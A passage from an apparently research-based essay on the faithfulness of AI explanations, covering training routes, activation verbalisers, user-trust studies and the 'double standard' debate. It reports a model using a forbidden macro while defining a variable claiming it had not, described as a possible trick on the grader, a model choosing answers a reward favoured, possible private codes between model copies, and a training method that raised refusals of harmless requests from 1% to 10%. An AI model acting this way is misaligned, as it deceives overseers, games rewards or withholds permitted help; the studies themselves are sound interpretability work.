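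There is also evidence for the structure route. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, a model reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its earlier layers. Neither copying nor reward can explain the difference, because the training text contained no explanations and nobody rewarded the model's reports.

All three routes probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each one matters in the models people use. They may also work together. A model with little information about its own decision fills its explanation with material from human writing, and training reinforces the versions that a judge likes. If so, removing poor human explanations from the training data would help only a little.

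### An experiment to separate the routes

Siegel and colleagues suggest using problems with several plausible solutions, and changing something that affects only some of them. A model that repeats the usual human explanation would describe the same solution every time. A version of the stocking experiment could take this further:

1. Train copies of one model to choose among four product descriptions. Half the copies learn to favour whichever comes last, and the other half learn to ignore the order.
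2. Within each half, train some copies on explanations in which shoppers mention only quality, and others on explanations in which shoppers also admit that the order swayed them.
3. Change the order of the products to find out when it affects a copy's choice, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Keep all the explanations about the same length.

If models copy the explanations they are shown, those shown explanations that mention product order should cite order whether or not it affects their choices, and those shown only explanations about quality should never cite it. If models have access to how they decided, those that favour the last product should cite order more often than those unaffected by order, even when both were shown the same explanations.

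To test structure, the researchers would repeat the first step with the same text, but train only earlier layers, as Atkinson and colleagues did. If the explanations now matched the choices, the problem was access. To test reward, they would take copies that explained themselves accurately and train them with a judge who marked down any mention of order. A second judge would have the same tastes but would also know whether changing the order changed the choice, and penalise explanations that left this out. If the first judge made models stop mentioning an influence that still affected them, and the second did not, reward would be the cause.

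The copying part of the experiment would be the hardest to do properly. Any model that can write an explanation has already been trained on many, so the experiment would measure the effect of adding a few more. A cleaner test would start with a model trained without any text in which people explain themselves, but such explanations appear in novels, letters, news reports and most conversations, and removing them might not leave enough text to train a model to write.

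## Can an explanation become less faithful by becoming more human-like?

Suppose a lender uses a simple model to decide on loans. It gives an applicant 1 point for a low income, 1 point for late payments and 3 points for living in a postcode the lender has flagged, and it refuses anyone with 3 points or more. An applicant with all three scores 5 points and is refused. A human loan officer would probably tell her she was refused because of her low income and late payments. Most people would accept that explanation, and few officers would want to mention the postcode.

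One way to test this explanation is to see whether a reader can use it to predict the model's other decisions. A reader who believes it will expect the model to refuse only those of the eight possible kinds of applicant with both a low income and late payments, and to accept the rest.

| Low income | Late payments | Flagged postcode | Points | Model's decision | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
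| No | No | No | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | Accept | Accept |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | Accept | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | Accept | Refuse (wrong) |
| No | No | Yes | 3 | Refuse | Accept (wrong) |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Refuse | Accept (wrong) |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | Refuse | Accept (wrong) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Refuse | Refuse |

The reader gets four out of eight right, which is no better than chance, while someone who heard only "the postcode" would get all eight right.

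Suppose the model instead gives 2 points for a low income, 2 for late payments and 1 for the postcode, and refuses anyone with 4 or more. It now refuses exactly those applicants who have both a low income and late payments. The loan officer's explanation predicts all eight decisions, and "the postcode" predicts four. The officer's explanation hasn't changed, but it has become faithful because the model now decides as the officer says.

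This is a test of simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes using it as the general test of a faithful explanation. An observer predicts the model's answers to related questions, with and without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should improve the predictions. The result depends heavily on which questions the observer gets. Suppose that out of 100 real applicants to the first lender, 45 have all three problems, 45 have none, 5 have only the flagged postcode, and 5 have a low income and late payments but live elsewhere. "Low income and late payments" would then correctly predict 90 of the 100 decisions, and the lender might think it a good explanation. But it would be wrong about the ten applicants whose cases show that the model is deciding by postcode.

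### Why the two might conflict

An explanation can be human-like in form or in content. "We refused you because you live in a flagged postcode" is human-like in form because it is an ordinary English sentence, and it differs from the officer's explanation only in the reason it gives. Putting the system's true reason into plain words need not make an explanation less faithful, but replacing that reason with the one a person would have given does, unless the system decided for that reason too.

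Models often don't work out answers the way people do. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum while separately looking up its last digit, a method schools don't teach. That method can be described in plain language, but a model that has to sound like a person adding will mention carrying the 1. In other cases, such as the film review that mentions Iran, people might well be swayed by the same thing as the model but would avoid saying so.

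People's preference for short explanations could also make human-like explanations less faithful. Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from the social sciences, reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and usually pick out one or two causes. This works well when those causes largely account for the event. Suppose, though, that a lender's model checks for ten equally important warning signs and refuses anyone with at least five. It refuses a man with five of them, and his letter mentions two. Both counted against him, but a reader who takes them as the whole explanation will expect the model to refuse only applicants who have both. That prediction is correct for 568 of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs, or 55%, while guessing "refuse" every time would be correct for 62%.

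The letter could instead have read "we refuse anyone with five of these ten warning signs", which is short and predicts every decision. The problem is the habit of naming a couple of causes when the decision came from a count of warning signs, more than the length of the explanation.

The aims of faithfulness and human-likeness agree when a task has one natural solution that people and capable models both use, as may have been the case for the questions Siegel and colleagues asked. But a reader can't tell from the explanation whether the model solved the task the way a person would.

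### Putting a model's internal state into English

A recent method tries to avoid the problem by generating explanations from the model's internal state instead of asking the model for its reasons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers record an activation, the long list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in a text.
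2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives these numbers in place of a word and writes a short description of them.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

Nobody has to tell the system what any activation means. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

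Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to relate to the activation's meaning. The two copies could develop a private code. Or the verbaliser could repeat the original text word for word, which Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also mention in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Since the reconstructor is a copy of the model, reading the same text would presumably put it into much the same state, and a person would learn nothing from the description.

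One part of the training makes the descriptions informative, and another keeps them readable and human-like in form. When the researchers started training with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial way of writing.

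This seems to have prevented a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But as training continued, the descriptions became more informative while the writing got steadily worse.

The descriptions also contained many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the versions that Anthropic released for four open models. Given only a description, another model could pick the original text's continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the original text or had no support in it. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name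 as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offers three different names, the last being "Tracy Ellzell". This wrong name may have earned a reward because "Ellzell" is close enough to "Grizzell" to help the reconstructor.

These percentages don't measure how often the descriptions misreport the model's state. If the model is preparing to write a word that has not yet appeared, a description that mentions the word could be correct without any support in the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured support in the text, not accuracy about the model's computation. They also found that false or unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted only verifiably false claims and found that the rate stayed about the same.

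Rewarding truth directly works better, up to a point. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which another model checked the descriptions against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they had used this reward throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which makes claims harder to prove false.

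### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that this method checks the wrong thing. The reconstructor can reproduce an activation from any description that identifies it, even one that doesn't correctly explain what the activation does.

A description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the second claim would not lower the score. Replacing it with something false, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reproduced numbers, regardless of which statement was true.

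The part about softening bad news is also more human-like because it attributes an intention, and the training cannot check such statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example in which Claude Mythos Preview, during testing, was told not to use macros in a script but used one and defined a variable stating that it had not. The descriptions of its internal state presented this as a trick to mislead the grader. It may have been, but successfully reproducing the activation would show at most that the description had identified a state, perhaps one related to graders, and not that the model meant to deceive one.

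Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the model's state to match, it gave odd numbers much more often.

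Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influenced what the model did. They doubt Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' suggestion that the second experiment reveals a belief about rewards, because a state that merely represented the instructions would respond in the same way. That seems right, but the experiment still shows that information about the reward affected the model's choice of an even number. This is a faithful explanation of the choice whether or not we call that information a belief.

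Their more serious objection is that researchers often can't run such a check where they most need one. They can't plant a hidden aim in a model that is already in use and then see whether the descriptions reveal it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise readers to look for recurring themes, distrust specific details and confirm any hypothesis by other means. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld worry that people who read only the announcement will treat the descriptions as testimony.

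The method has also had limited success with hidden influences. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one question with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got this last question wrong, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the mistake. They then asked another model to judge whether it had, using the verbaliser's description of Qwen's internal state. The second model's performance improved early in the verbaliser's training and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that the internal state may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the square. Smith and Miller made a similar point about the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments.

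### Rewarding readable reasoning

Developers have also tried to make chains of thought more readable. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by rewarding good results. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model performed impressively, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek first trained the next model, R1, on examples of reasoning, including some from R1-Zero that people had selected and corrected. It then added a reward for keeping to one language.

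*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tests the effect of this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, its maths results were about the same and its coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the worse coding results because people prefer text they can read. *Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Removing a language reward made a small multilingual model more accurate, but the model then answered every question in English.

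These are losses in performance, and neither experiment measured faithfulness. The losses may be a mildly encouraging sign that the written reasoning affects the answer, since restricting its language should not otherwise make the answer worse. But an extra reward could also lower performance by interfering with the main one. The reward might have led the model to do some of its work outside the text, making the text less faithful, or the model might have done the same work in a single language. Researchers could test this by altering written steps in models trained with and without the reward and comparing how often the answers change.

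The corrected examples are more worrying than the language reward because they can change the content of the reasoning as well as its form. An editor who rewrites a confusing step so that it makes sense cannot know whether or how the model used the original. A model trained on the edited examples learns to write steps that make sense to the editor, but it may not use those steps to reach its answer.

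### The case for simplifying

There is a reasonable case for caring less about exactness. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that explanations that make sense in users' situations may serve them better than exhaustive technical detail. It cites research on teaching which suggests that slightly simplified explanations often work better than precise ones that people can't follow. Users in its study found correct technical explanations unintelligible and wanted concrete examples connected to the care they were giving. However, one expert it quotes warned that in critical medical uses "it may be more fatal if one has a false explanation".

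Simplifying an explanation is different from making it plausible, as the second lender's model shows. It adds 1 point for a flagged postcode, but that point never changes a decision. An explanation that leaves out the postcode is therefore simplified but still faithful to the model's decisions, though not to its arithmetic. The same explanation would not be a simplification of the first lender's model. An applicant to the second lender can rely on the explanation to learn whether moving house would help. An engineer considering raising the threshold from 4 points to 5 can't, because the model would then refuse only people with all three problems, and the postcode would matter. How much we can leave out depends on what the reader wants to do, and we can check whether we left out too much by testing predictions made from the explanation.

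An exact explanation has little value if nobody can use it. A complete printout of a model's calculations would be faithful, but it would not help a reader predict what the model would do. It would therefore fail a test of simulatability, while a human-like explanation that captured the main causes in plain words would do much better. This is an advantage of such tests, but it also means that a poor score can come from either a false explanation or a confused reader.

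Explanations can also be both plausible and faithful. *LExT* (2025) compared several models' explanations of answers to medical questions. Llama and Gemma scored well on both measures, MMed-Llama3 and BioMistral wrote highly plausible explanations that were less faithful, and Phi 3.5 and Meditron did poorly on both. But these models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how making one model's explanations more convincing would affect their faithfulness.

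### What convincing explanations do to readers

The conflict would do less harm if people could spot unfaithful explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. But an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful. Most user studies measure whether people trust the answer, and only a few provide evidence on whether they can judge the explanation.

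Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people, in five groups of 25, difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a post hoc argument that the answer was right, or post hoc arguments both for and against the answer. The last column of the table gives what the researchers call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

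| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The paper's table does not really support its abstract's claim that chains of thought and post hoc explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers and almost exactly as many wrong ones. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 judgements behind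 each figure. Giving both sides looks best, although its lead is also small. People defending a decision seldom add the case against it, so the most useful format here may also have been one of the less human-like.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, a question more relevant to faithfulness. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the full chains of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments after seeing R1's answers, so the arguments could match R1's reasoning only by luck. People still found them the most helpful guide to it. The chains of thought may not have been fully faithful either, but R1 had at least written them on the way to its answers.

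People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and were correct in 67% of their judgements. Perhaps wrong answers tend to come with confusing reasoning. If so, editing the reasoning to be clearer would remove a useful warning.

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with explanations that were certain to be unfaithful. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, then saw the supposed predictions of an AI and could change their guesses. There was no AI, and the predictions were right only half the time. Half the participants also saw explanations, which the researchers had produced by picking a line of the lyrics at random and asking ChatGPT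 to explain why it had been decisive. According to one explanation, an Austrian song would win because a line about having thought it was too late suggested determination. The explanation also praised the singer's delivery, though the AI had supposedly seen only the lyrics, the artist's name and the country.

The explanations did not persuade people to follow the predictions. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its suggestion only 8% of the time. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with 10 without. On a trust questionnaire running from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, but only 31 people completed it. No difference in switching or trust was statistically significant. Perhaps the clearest result is that most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and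 nobody pointed out that some included information the AI could not have had. The study had no group with faithful explanations, so it can't show whether people would have preferred them.

Larger studies suggest that explanations can affect trust without helping people. In *Understanding How Large Language Model Reasoning Traces Influence Performance and Metacognition* (Fernandes et al., 2026), 559 people solved ten problems like those in the American law school entrance test. People who saw a summary of the model's reasoning trusted the model more than those who saw only its answer, but did no better on the problems. In an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true, then received feedback from an honest or deceptive AI, with or without an explanation. The researchers report that deceptive explanations amplified misinformation.

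People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors better in a simple list of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and reported high trust and little willingness to check.

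### What nobody has measured

These studies show that people are poor judges of explanations, but not that making an explanation more human-like makes it less faithful. In the closest test with readers that Palod and colleagues mention, Sharma and colleagues found that people trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones when they saw only one kind. Readers may therefore not notice a loss of faithfulness, but the finding doesn't show what causes it.

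Researchers could experiment on a model like the first lender's, where they know the postcode determines the decision. They would keep the model's decisions fixed and train its explanations, in stages, to be more like a loan officer's. Some copies would learn only the officer's style, while others would also learn to give the officer's reasons. At each stage, one group of people would rate how human the explanations sounded, and another would use them to predict decisions about applicants such as those with a flagged postcode but a good income. All the explanations would have to be about the same length, since Siegel and colleagues found that length alone can change a faithfulness score. If predictions became less accurate only when the model learned the officer's reasons, developers could keep making explanations more readable as long as they didn't change the reasons given. Neither kind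 of training should make predictions less accurate for the second lender's model.

The researchers would also need more than one measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every existing measure is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that their results can differ between tasks and models. Predicting decisions would catch an explanation that left out the postcode, but not one that attributed the refusal to the applicant's local branch, if that branch served all the flagged postcodes and no others. To find that mistake, someone would have to change only the branch in an application and see whether the model still refused it.

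## Should AI explanations meet a stricter standard than human ones?

A loan officer who refuses an applicant may be wrong about her own reasons. If her bank accepts her explanation anyway, it seems unfair to reject a model's explanation for being no more reliable. Several philosophers have defended this view, and others have replied that people and AI systems differ in ways that matter.

### The double standard argument

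The best-known defence comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People's decisions are about as opaque as those of AI systems, meaning that nobody fully knows what produced them.
2. We accept people's decisions if they can give ordinary reasons for them.
3. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind.
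4. No other difference between people and AI systems justifies asking for more.
5. So we should not ask AI systems for more.

They use "ordinary reasons" to mean what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explanations from the intentional stance, which cite beliefs and desires and ignore the mechanism. For example, people accept that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she had spent too much the week before and is saving for a house, without asking about her neurons. Similarly, an insurer's model might output the explanation that a driver would have paid the lowest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

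Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but object to demands to see a system's inner workings. In 2018, a House of Lords committee said that no AI system should make decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues reply that judges and doctors can't give such explanations either, and that the rule could keep out the systems that would most improve law and medicine. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) makes a similar case for language models, arguing that users can judge whether a model's argument is logical without knowing which of its neurons were active.

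This argument doesn't justify false explanations. The driver's explanation is a claim about what would have changed the decision, and the insurer can test it by running the model again with less night driving. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a later paper in which Zerilli proposes that AI explanations should predict a system's outputs at least as well as people's explanations predict their behavior. Researchers could measure that, although Peters knew of no study that had compared the two.

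### Are people's decisions as opaque?

Zerilli and colleagues support their first premise mainly with research on bias. They cite evidence that people are often unaware of their own prejudices, that publicity about a case affects judges roughly as much as it affects jurors, and that people give recent events too much weight. They also quote a researcher who says that lenders base their decisions largely on how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds. They don't cite Nisbett and Wilson or the choice blindness experiments.

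Much of this evidence shows that irrelevant things influence people, not that people misreport those influences. A judge swayed by newspaper coverage, for example, might well suspect that it had affected her. The research on unconscious prejudice is more relevant, because people can't report a prejudice they don't know they have.

Zerilli and colleagues also argue that when a judge says how much weight she gave each factor, the process that set those weights remains hidden. That may be true, but they also say the weights are perhaps the most useful thing for the person affected to know. In Morris and colleagues' 2025 studies, people choosing between homes reported their weights quite accurately, so people can sometimes supply this part of an explanation. Nobody has shown that people are as accurate when they judge defendants or job applicants.

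Others have used choice blindness to support the first premise. According to Peters, the philosopher Buckner cites it as evidence that people have no direct access to what determines their decisions, and concludes that a fair assessment would score people and neural networks about the same. Grassi and colleagues' 2025 experiments weaken this evidence without eliminating it, because participants had noticed many, but not all, of the swaps they didn't object to.

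The premise also oversimplifies AI. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' self-explanations helped an observer predict their behaviour in every model it tested, so these models are not completely opaque either. How people and models compare probably depends on the task. Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues start from the claim that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives and conclude that human decisions are not more transparent, which frequent mistakes alone do not establish.

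If people and AI systems really are equally opaque, we could respond by trusting both less. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) takes this view, noting that cognitive scientists check what people say about their decisions rather than assuming it reveals the causes. On this view, the second premise is the weak one, because we shouldn't simply accept people's reasons for important decisions.

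### Why people's decisions seem clearer

Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human experts. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes three of their experiments.

In one study, each online participant considered one of three decisions: whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed a disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. Some read that a human expert would decide, and others that an algorithm would. They then rated how well they understood the decision process. In all three cases, participants thought they understood the expert's process better than the algorithm's.

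Another group had to explain how the expert or algorithm would decide before giving their ratings, which tends to make people more realistic about what they understand. Their ratings were lower for both, especially for the expert, and in some cases the gap between expert and algorithm disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people assume experts think much as they do, and the other two experiments suggest that this explains the difference. Telling people that even non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk made them think they understood the expert better, but not the algorithm. Having people think about how they differed from a radiologist made them think they understood the radiologist less well, but the same exercise made no difference for an algorithm.

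These ratings measure how well people think they understand a decision, not how well they actually understand it. The experiments suggest that some people favour a double standard for a bad reason, but there could still be good reasons for one. Bonezzi and colleagues add that holding opaque algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people may harm society. As Young says, this argument depends on showing that the algorithms are more accurate at hiring, healthcare or sentencing.

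### When ordinary reasons are not enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation in which they think a higher standard is right.

One is when a system's design causes something to go wrong. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong signal about the plane's angle, and software meant to keep the plane stable pushed its nose down. In ordinary terms, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. This description leaves out the design's heavy reliance on one sensor, which is what investigators most need to know.

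We sometimes explain people's behaviour in a similar way. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder and don't look for their reasons. But we usually know too little about the brain to explain decisions this way, whereas engineers can often inspect software. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that because we choose how to design algorithms, we are more responsible for what they do than for what other people do.

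The crash shows that engineers need a different explanation from the one that would satisfy most passengers. The argument extends less clearly to modern AI models. The engineers could identify the faulty sensor once they looked for it, but people with access to all of a network's billions of learned numbers may still be unable to find the equivalent fault.

The other situation is when a system has no ordinary reasons to give. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures using 1,200 pixel values. One of the features it relies on is

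x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A separate program could offer an approximate reason in plain language, but they say we couldn't check that it was faithful. They conclude that we have to explain such a system by its design.

If Günther and Kasirzadeh are right, Zerilli and colleagues' third premise is false for some systems. But someone whose passport photo a network has rejected would gain nothing from this formula. A better conclusion might be that nobody should use the network where people are owed a reason. Günther and Kasirzadeh are also too pessimistic about whether approximate reasons can be checked. If the explanation is that the network responds to ears, researchers can edit the ears in the photo and see whether the network's output changes.

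Unlike this network, language models can nearly always give an ordinary reason, but it is hard to find out whether that reason is true.

### Equal opacity, unequal risk

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that AI can be as transparent as people but argues that this is not enough, because the hidden parts of human and AI decision-making may not be equally dangerous. Human decision-making evolved slowly, and its hidden parts are much the same from person to person, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their training data, design and goals.

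Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because it follows its instructions in a strange way. No person would choose that, however opaque people are. Hill also worries that AI will discriminate in new ways. Regulators know that a loan officer may be prejudiced against certain accents, but they may not think to check whether a model marks down people who apply late at night from a particular type of phone. The problem is worse if the model can give plausible reasons for its decisions, because those reasons would hide what it was doing.

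Hill doesn't consider this a double standard. Hill argues that we shouldn't trust new kinds of people with our decisions either, if they varied and changed as much as AI systems do and their hidden processes might be as indifferent to human concerns. Zerilli and colleagues also say that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what is deciding. The two sides agree on this principle but disagree about whether AI is riskier.

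The answer will vary between systems. A simple loan model that hasn't changed for ten years may be more predictable than a newly appointed manager. Hill may also overestimate how well we know people's hidden influences, since Nisbett and Wilson often predicted them wrongly. If the concern is danger, we need evidence that a system is safe. Explanations may provide some of it, and so may testing the system on thousands of cases.

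### Acting on the reasons one gives

Peters objects to the first premise for a different reason, which draws on the idea that giving a reason is a kind of commitment:

1. People who give a reason tend to act on it afterwards.
2. So a reason that played no part in one decision can help to cause later ones.
3. An AI explanation system has no such influence on the model whose decisions it explains.
4. So people's explanations can correct themselves over time, while AI explanations stay wrong until somebody fixes them.

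Peters gives the example of a model that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The model uses their ethnicity, but a separate explanation program reports that age was decisive, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. This explanation will often predict the model's decisions correctly, but it will be wrong whenever age and ethnicity would lead to different predictions. By contrast, a human official who cited age would feel some pressure to base future decisions on age.

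Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI for this reason. He accepts that people don't always live up to the reasons they give. The experiments in which people kept attitudes they had argued for give his first premise some support. He also argues that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, which suggests those reasons are mostly reliable.

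That last argument is weak, because people often can't tell whether someone has kept to a stated reason. Listeners can also be easy to satisfy. Zerilli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if she gave a reason, even the empty one that she had to make copies. Peters does say that the effect should be strongest where others check decisions, as in medicine and the courts. He mentions Maclure's related argument that institutions with norms and checks make up for the limits of individual minds, but institutions can check AI decisions too.

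Peters also warns that people may assume an AI system will act on the reasons it gives. They have learned to trust people who give the same kind of reasons, because those people usually try to act on them.

### Do language models act on their stated reasons?

Peters was writing about systems in which one program decides and another explains. A language model does both, and what it writes can influence what it does next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that only 37% of agents' decisions were settled before their written reasoning first mentioned an action as the decision. In most cases, the agent was writing about its choice while that choice could still change. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), doing so altered some models' choices between risky options, although more than half of the reasoning models remained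 stable.

An answer can also affect later answers in the same conversation. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested this on 22 models with six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 topics. For example, Armstrong made it look as though a model had answered "yes" or "no" to "Is chess a sport?", then measured how this changed its answer to another question about chess. The earlier answer shifted the later one, although the conversation contained no request for consistency. Removing a single pattern from the model's internal state left at most 17% of the effect.

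This is the sort of influence Peters thought AI systems lacked, but it isn't much like a commitment. In one model, changing only the opening instructions reversed the direction in which the components behind the effect pushed the later answer. Armstrong tested planted one-word answers, so his results may not apply to reasons. The effect would also disappear if a bank gave each applicant a new conversation, because the model would no longer see what it had told the previous applicant.

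Training can have a more lasting effect. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for rules describing how it handles sensitive requests. One rule was that it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, but it wrote an argument that non-western thinkers should be ignored when a user asked for one. The researchers then rewarded the model when a panel of AI judges found that its rules and responses matched. They trained one version to change its rules, another to change its responses, and a third to change both.

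To measure how informative the rules were, they had another AI predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing its rules. They then calculated

gain = (accuracy with rules − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the rules raise accuracy from 60% to 92%, for example, the gain is 0.32/0.40 = 0.8. A negative gain means the rules made the predictions worse. In a separate test, an AI used the rules to write requests that the model should refuse, and the researchers checked whether the model refused them.

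| What training changed | Gain from seeing the rules | Refused when its rules implied it would |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| Rules | 0.81 | 92% |
| Responses | −0.29 | 62% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |

Changing the responses to fit the rules is the closest equivalent to what Peters describes. It cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 1% to 10%. Seeing the model's rules also made predictions about borderline requests worse. Pres and colleagues say this training mainly changed what the model did and left its rules vague. The same must be true of people. A manager who says she hires for "fit" can stick to that reason for years without becoming any easier to predict.

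The stated rules may not have improved the model's conduct, either. The researchers trained a comparison version to respond well without showing the judges any rules, and it did slightly better on the refusal test.

So Peters's third premise no longer holds for every AI system. Developers can make a model act on its stated reasons, but changing the reasons to fit its behaviour worked much better for predicting this model. People presumably find it harder to change their stated reasons in this way, because they would have to know how they really decide.

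Models still lack a stake in being consistent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that evidence of self-knowledge in models doesn't show that they take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A person who breaks her own rule may face criticism, but a model that breaks its rule loses nothing, and someone else has to notice and retrain it. This difference matters if we want to hold the model responsible, but it matters less if we only want to predict its decisions and have tested how closely it follows its rules.

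### More detail, or better evidence?

A stricter standard could require AI explanations to be more detailed, to be accurate more often, or to come with better evidence of their accuracy. The differences between people and AI systems mostly support asking for better evidence.

One difference is that a model may decide millions of cases, while a loan officer decides perhaps a few hundred a year. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people, such as heads of government and supreme court judges, also make decisions that affect millions, and that we should hold anyone with that much influence to a high standard. This is a good reason not to single out AI, but it also implies that a widely used model should meet the standard we set for a supreme court rather than a loan officer.

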